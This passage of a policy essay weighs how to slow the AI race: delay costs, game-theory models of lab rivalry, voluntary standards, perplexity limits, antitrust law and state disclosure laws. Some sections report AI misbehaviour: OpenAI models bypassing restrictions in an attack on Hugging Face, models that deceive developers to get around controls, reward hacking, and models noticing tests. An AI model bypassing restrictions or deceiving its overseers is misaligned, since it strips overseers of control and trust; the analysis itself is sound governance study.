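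Some people who take the danger seriously think a year or two is far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use a pause to raise human intelligence, so that smarter researchers could work on alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes labs can build AI safely, or how he would find out if they could not.

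A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who ignored the pause would catch up with the leader in a little over two years with a tenth of the leader's computing power, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. Progress might slow if most researchers stopped, or speed up if AI did the research. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

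He prefers repeated checks to a single pause followed by a return to racing. Each stage of development would go ahead once it met the required standard. This keeps much of the appeal of iteration, because researchers still learn from each generation of models before they build the next, but a lab would have to show that it had learned enough to proceed.

### What does delay cost?

Slowing AI development could do the most harm by delaying medical progress. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay could lead to up to 60 million deaths if safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. The real number would be much lower because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Amodei, who is optimistic, expects AI to take five to ten years to cure most major diseases. Scientists could also keep using existing models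 during a slowdown.

The cost of slower growth is harder to estimate. If advanced AI added one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay would leave the economy about 1 per cent smaller in each later year than it would be without the delay. But businesses take time to adopt existing AI. Altman expected rapid disruption after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but now says he underestimated the economy's inertia. While companies are still learning to use current models, a delay to the next one costs them less.

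Delay also prolongs people's exposure to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the chance that a threat other than AI destroys civilisation at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. That chance could rise during a slowdown if existing models spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improve. A slowdown in one country could also let foreign rivals catch up.

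A simple calculation weighs the harms of delay against its benefit. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if developers build it now, and d the chance that a person dies of something else during a year's delay. Without the delay, the person survives to benefit with probability 1 − p. If the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by c, that probability becomes (1 − d)(1 − p + c). Waiting is better when c is greater than d(1 − p)/(1 − d).

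Carlsmith takes d to be 0.75 per cent, which is 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent because he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. The same formula applies to civilisation as a whole, using Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 per cent. The table gives the smallest fall in catastrophe risk that would justify a year's delay.

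| Yearly risk from other causes | Catastrophe risk now 10% | Catastrophe risk now 50% | Catastrophe risk now 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (civilisation) | 0.09 points | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.75% (a person, Carlsmith) | 0.68 points | 0.38 points | 0.08 points |
| 2.5% (a person, Bostrom) | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | 0.26 points |

The required fall in risk is smaller when the present risk is high, because a person who will probably die in the catastrophe loses little by waiting. The formula favours speed, since it assumes that safe superintelligence would remove all other risks at once. Even so, a one-year delay easily meets the requirement if researchers learn at close to the rate in Gan's model, where the best common rule with a 12-month limit lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent. If they learn nothing, the delay fails to meet it in every case.

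Each further year of delay has to pass the same test, which gets harder to pass as researchers use up the easiest discoveries. Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, concludes that a delay of a few years at most would usually be worthwhile. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks that at least a few years would probably be justified, and perhaps many more. But he warns supporters of restraint against demanding near-certainty before development resumes, because the other risks continue in the meantime.

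## Can the labs set common standards without government?

The repeated checks Carlsmith wants require a standard that every lab accepts and a way to confirm that each lab has met it. Most of the race models suggest that rivals won't hold back unless forced to, but in these models each lab chooses its speed or its precautions only once. Fudenberg and Koh modeled two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They found that profit alone can make both slow down if the danger is large enough and neither can hide its progress for long.

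### When would two rivals slow down by themselves?

In this model, each company picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An AI system that is already above the threshold when a pause begins stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

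Each unit of progress raises a company's own profit by a proportion a and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion b. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far the companies are above the threshold. Two companies that start level, exactly at the threshold, can then compare two futures:

- If both race, each company's profit grows by a − b, or 10 per cent per period, for as long as disaster holds off.
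- If both keep pace with safety, they advance half as fast. Profit grows by 5 per cent per period, without danger.

Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, and a hazard of 5 per cent per period exactly cancels that gain. In general, pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together when:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

At or above this cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium, because a company that breaks away can expect its rival to start racing too. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, or 15 per cent in this example, because a company that slows to the speed of safety for one period while its rival races on gives up about 15 per cent of its later profits. A company with a lead would slow down against a rival that never does only if the hazard were above that level.

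Between 5 and 15 per cent, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company does best by holding back if it is confident that the other will too, which is not the case in a prisoner's dilemma. A common standard could help a great deal, even without penalties, as long as each company trusted the other to follow it.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 2 and 6 per cent, because racing then has less advantage over pacing. In Gan's model, by contrast, racing labs speed up when safety research improves. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that some speed is entirely safe, while Gan assumes that every speed carries some danger.

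Fiercer rivalry gives the companies more to gain from restraint. If b is 0.29, nearly all of a company's gain comes at its rival's expense, and both would be better off with joint pacing at a hazard of only 0.5 per cent. But they can still get stuck in a race, because the upper cutoff stays at 15 per cent.

Voluntary pacing is also easier to start before models have moved far beyond what their developers can control. When one company is ahead, pacing begins with the leader holding back while the follower catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader would have to wait a long time, losing growth while the danger continued, so it does better to keep racing.

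Today's labs probably do not face a hazard high enough for profit alone to restrain them. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year. If racing adds even 50 percentage points a year to a lab's growth, the lower cutoff is a hazard of 50 per cent a year, or about a 39 per cent chance of disaster within twelve months. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent over five years, or a hazard of about 3.6 per cent a year. Many of the catastrophes the panel had in mind would also leave the labs in business. But the model includes only lost profits, so executives who also care about the people a disaster would kill should accept restraint at a lower hazard.

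### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Labs use their models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance months late. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before one company can see what the other has built. During the lag, a company can break the agreement unnoticed. By the time its rival responds, the company has a lead that it keeps even if both race from then on.

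The table continues the example, assuming that the companies discount future profits by 20 per cent per period. The lags follow from the model's equations.

| Hazard per period | Longest lag at which joint pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing never holds |
| 7% | 1.4 periods |
| 10% | 4.1 periods |
| 12% | 6.8 periods |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. A team that knows a rival's ability learns only how much risk it must take to win. When labs can respond, the same knowledge lets them punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment discourages it. Labs now release models every few months, so they are closer to this second case. Armstrong's result may still apply near the end of a race, when one more step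 could decide the outcome and no lab has time to react.

Both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's different verdicts on hacking ability showed that real labs do not. If two labs promised to stop at the threshold but placed it differently, each could accuse the other of cheating even though both were honest. Voluntary pacing therefore requires a shared way to measure danger as well as a way to observe what rival labs are doing.

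### What can one careful lab achieve?

Gan calculated what happens if one of three racing labs cuts its capability research to the level that a common rule would set, 0.06 per cent of its computing power. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Under a milder limit of 10 per cent, the probability falls to 68 per cent if one lab adopts it alone and to 52 per cent if all three adopt it.

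When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is relatively small. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly at the threshold between the two, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace. With four labs and the same prize, the rivals would speed up.

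In Gan's model, a promise by all three labs to adopt the slower speed would not last, because each could gain by breaking it. This result is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's, again because rivals cannot respond. Gan's labs fix their research share for the whole takeoff, so a lab that breaks the promise never faces retaliation. Which model fits better depends on how quickly labs can detect a broken promise and how much a head start is worth by then.

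Outsiders can currently detect very little. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run it postponed, and that nobody outside will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next. The one piece of outside support for the delay is that Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts on that basis that something changed.

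### Inspectors inside the labs

In September, Amodei proposed a plan in three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, as well as the finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
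3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion from theory. If an evaluator reveals internal progress before a model's release, the lag before others learn of it shrinks or disappears, and a lab has less to gain from secretly breaking away.

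Outside evaluators can help labs keep to common standards only if rivals learn what the evaluators see. The METR researchers at Anthropic could in principle disclose publicly that the company had started a training run early. But OpenAI's evaluators will not check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments, so they do little to reassure Anthropic that OpenAI is holding back. Evaluators whose contracts last weeks or months could also miss a breach that happens after they leave.

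Amodei's plan includes a role for government. He called on governments to require other labs to match Anthropic's first step, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step face legal obstacles that only government support can remove.

### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He wanted substantial funding, mostly from the industry, so that the body could hire excellent technical staff and afford the computing power for large-scale tests. By mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

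Such a body could run the same tests on every lab's models and give the labs the common threshold that voluntary pacing needs. But it would depend on money from the companies it examined, which is an obvious weakness. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, went further and accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel.

FINRA also depends on government. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. An AI lab, by contrast, could leave a voluntary body, and would be most tempted to do so when its test results were worst. Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar objection in September when he called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

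### What the White House Accord covers

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Gan describes four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
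2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord has no penalties, does not require anyone to publish the audits, and sets no limit on speed. It leaves open whether governments should later turn the four layers into law.

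The Accord's audits could still reduce danger by making labs do more or better safety work, though the racing labs in Gan's model offset part of any such gain by speeding up. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept their present speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the lower danger would lead them to raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

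Most of the benefit remains in these calculations, so the Accord would be worth having if its audits worked. Gan has no way to estimate whether they will. The model also implies that making the four layers compulsory would not remove the incentive to race, because a lab could pass every audit and still gain by arriving first.

### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

In late November, OpenAI proposed a measure that could apply to speed. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

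A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaging this over a long text gives the model's loss, and raising e to the power of the loss gives its perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options.

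Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in pre-training, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. The measure also avoids some of the problems with safety benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models have outgrown many tests but not this measure. Because it uses the probabilities directly, the result also depends much less on how skilfully a tester prompts the model.

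Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until researchers had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI wants the first milestone to concern monitoring. The company complained that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. It wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The statement gives no figure for the first limit and names no one to enforce it.

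On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" initiative by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

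| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Limits on computing power could miss strong models too. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer.

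A limit on pre-training could make models more dangerous. Labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its reward instead of doing what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pre-training also showed less misaligned behaviour, with the score falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned against reading too much into this trend, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

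Labs could manipulate the measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model without the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe, because it is a definite number. Pachocki himself had noted that results are hard to compare across labs, do not correspond to particular dangers, and miss progress outside pre-training, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

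Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of the proposal, in which labs would train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a better system. Kaplan likewise wants to combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to develop its successor.

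These objections are strong against a single limit on loss, as the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 shows. They matter less if the purpose is to let rivals see each other's progress. Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures they normally keep secret, though no law required it. But the curves show what each company had already trained, and a lab that wanted to break away could stop updating its curve.

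### What may competitors lawfully agree?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. A promise by several labs to stop developing or releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, calls this a key barrier to cooperation on safety.

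The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells its rivals, who then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to stop together carries the most risk. The labs could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still restrict what another could sell.

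For a pause to be credible, labs need firm commitments, notice of each other's failures, verification and some consequence for cheating, but these features would also help prove an agreement in an antitrust case. The kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe might partly avoid this problem, because each company watches the other and responds without needing a contract. American courts generally do not treat parallel behaviour by itself as an illegal agreement. But if executives also discuss their plans at regular meetings, a plaintiff can argue that the companies agreed to act in parallel. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the standards meetings in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

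Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a closely monitored pause in AI development, since the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had not bought the labs' products. But a lab's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by states that need not follow the federal government's lead.

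Chatbot subscribers brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within a week of Amodei's September essay. They alleged that the labs' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If the executives only endorsed an essay, the claim looks weak on Felstead's analysis, because each lab could still choose its own speed. The lawsuit may still make the executives more careful about what they say to each other.

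Cooperation that does not restrict output carries much less antitrust risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that joint testing and sharing research could qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss. The act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. So labs can probably develop shared safety benchmarks and tell each other about accidents, but they have much less protection if they agree on what to do when a model fails.

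Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even lawful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter collaboration that is demonstrably beneficial. It suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models that were already public when they tested each other's systems in 2025. The labs also have an interest in emphasising this obstacle, since it gives them a respectable reason not to slow down. Antitrust law does not stop any lab from pausing alone, publishing its test results or admitting inspectors.

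Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reported. Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the labs' antitrust risk. Congress could let labs restrict output in response to specific dangers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. It could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They had opened a public inquiry on the subject by June 2026. Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

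Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Felstead also rejects a general exemption for AI labs, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. Guidance would probably be enough for common tests and accident reports. It would give less protection to a shared limit on the speed of AI development, since regulators' guidance does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing.

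A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a legal order are not conspiring with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to adopt it. By the end of November, Amodei was also asking for legislation, and thezvi reports that Amodei presented its five central elements as a minimum.

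## Which government rules would act on the race itself?

A law can require every lab to do more safety work without changing its reasons to hurry. In Gan's model, those reasons are the prize for arriving first and each lab's indifference to the harm its speed may do to others. A rule acts on the race if it weakens either reason or limits speed regardless of what the labs prefer. Governments can regulate what a lab discloses, what it tests, whether it may release a model, how fast it advances, and what it pays if harm follows.

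The reward for speed roughly indicates how strong a rule has to be. In Gan's main case, a month's delay costs a lab about 2.5 per cent of its value because it lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize. For a company worth $1.8 trillion, as Anthropic was after its stock-market debut, that is $45 billion. The sum is only illustrative, but it is far larger than the fines in the laws that now cover frontier labs.

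### What must a lab disclose?

Most of those laws concern disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Those that also earn over $500 million a year have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

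New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's duties but gives labs less time to report an incident. It also creates a lab-funded office that can add reporting requirements.

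The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply, though Meta declined to sign it. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, define their own tiers of risk and explain which risks they would accept.

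| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | Each lab | Each lab | Each lab, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
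| Power to take a dangerous model off the market | None | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

None of the three sets a common benchmark or a pass mark. The EU's requirement for standardised protocols comes closest, and could lead to a common benchmark if a standards body wrote one. The two American laws require a lab to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but not to reach any score. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) confirms that this was deliberate, stating that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. To win over opponents, legislators had also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

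Disclosure could still slow a race. Customers and investors might avoid a lab that reports bad results, and a lab that has published a promise can be fined for breaking it. Better information also helps legislators write the next law. But customers cannot compare labs that set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. The fines are also small. Anthropic earned $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. At the EU's maximum rate of three per cent, a fine on its revenue over those months would be about $1 billion, a serious sum but a small fraction of $45 billion.

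Making a lab's own promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a lab may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He also worries that any lab could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking the exercise seriously.

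The computing threshold may leave out strong models too. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027. By Kaplan's count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that figure. If he included the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law does, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish risk summaries for most of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by January 2027.

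### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting rules

The summer's best-known incident exposed another gap. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

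Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply these conditions to the attack on Hugging Face in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI's models had bypassed their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack on another company. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. In August a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the incident voluntarily, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company later asked the state to strengthen the law.

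Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law requires people to know too much before they report. Investigators often need the details of an incident to decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether catastrophe has become more likely, and reports are meant to supply those details. Arnold and Llerena would require labs to report unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those involving unreleased models, even when no harm follows.

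Arnold and Llerena also warn that a reporting rule can discourage the risk assessments it is supposed to reveal. If a lab must report only what its assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it can reduce its obligations by looking less hard. This also saves time for a lab in a hurry. They suggest minimum requirements for assessments and reports on a fixed schedule. The schedule would also remove some of the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

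### Should a lab need permission to release a model?

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, auditors must check each developer's compliance with its safety framework every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Developers will still write their own frameworks, so an audit may confirm that a developer met a weak standard.

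In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a common, legally enforceable standard modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

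Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have burdened developers and missed the worst risks. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models had made the danger clear in cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. He wanted legal limits on the blocking power to prevent political favouritism. That same month, the government used export-control law to suspend two Anthropic models, intervening without a process designed for the purpose.

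Requiring models to meet a minimum safety standard before release could change a lab's incentives in a way that disclosure does not. A lab would gain less from finishing a model early if the model was too unsafe to release. A lab whose model passed on the first attempt would overtake a faster rival that had to fix its own, so safety work would help a lab compete.

A pre-release review reduces labs' reason to hurry only if carelessly built models fail it more often. If every model passes after 60 days, each lab releases its model 60 days later, and a lab that finishes a month before its rival still reaches customers a month earlier. Society gets more time to prepare, but the labs have the same reason to hurry. Models that recognise when they are being tested, and labs that train models to pass the tests, would further weaken the link between safety and passing.

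The June proposal also leaves out internal deployment. A lab whose model is blocked from release could lose sales but still use the model to develop the next one. If the main prize is a lead in recursive self-improvement, a rule on release leaves that prize in place. The rule might even free computing power for research, because a lab that cannot sell its newest model has fewer customers to serve.

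### Limits on how fast a lab may advance

Amodei's proposal of 30 November covers this gap with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. Under the fifth principle, authorities could stop the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

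The speed limit would be a waiting period. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a lab that finished a significantly more capable model would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an authority could extend that period considerably. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. If a lab finishes a new model every three months, a 90-day wait means each model can help build only the model after next.

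A waiting period reduces the advantage that having the best model gives a lab in building the next one, which Amodei considers the most dangerous part of the race. But the wait is the same for every lab, so the lab that finishes first also gets permission first. Someone must also decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A lab could release a series of small improvements to stay below that threshold, or use the new model for work that the lab describes as safety research.

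Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A ban that worked would remove what the labs are racing to build, along with any good it might have done.

The AI Futures Project proposes regulating how labs divide their computing power. Its main example would require a lab to spend at least 70 per cent on running models for outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. Labs could keep earning money from existing models while developing new ones more slowly. Setting the customer share at 100 per cent would amount to a pause in development.

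An inspector would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project therefore wants labs to publish the code and results of nearly everything they do with the safety share. A lab that secretly used the share for capability research would fund the work alone while every competitor shared the benefit, so it would gain little by cheating. But a lab might keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with about 5 per cent and raising the share as the rules improve.

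Even with these rules, the group assumes that capability findings from safety research would be worth another 5 per cent of computing power, bringing the total to 10 per cent. This happens to equal the milder common limit in Gan's model, which lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 52 per cent when it applied to all three labs. Gan's labs spend only 5 per cent on safety, so spending a quarter would probably lower the risk further.

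These limits act on the race more directly than the others, because a lab cannot respond to a rival by moving more computing power into capability research. Each lab would still gain from breaking the limit, so auditors would need extensive access. For example, a lab might pay another company to generate training data and count the work as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

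Fixed shares also slow development most when models are less capable, but the group expects time to be most valuable later. One alternative is to let labs do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if progress was slow and a large effect if AI began to improve itself quickly, so people who doubt that AI will do so have less reason to object. The public would also get to use each model before labs used it to build its successor.

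The AI Futures Project's preferred system would cap each lab's risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would set the limit, for instance a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Three labs at that limit for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42 per cent. The group admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group doubts that labs could easily do better during such rapid change.

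A cap on risk would reward a lab for any effective precaution, including a slower but safer training method. It would also be the easiest of these rules to abuse, because it depends on estimates that nobody can check against experience. Labs would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. An auditor who counts computing power has less room to skew the result in either direction.

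### What must a lab pay if harm follows?

Liability makes a lab pay for some of the harm it causes, so it has less reason to ignore the danger to others. But the lab still gains from moving fast.

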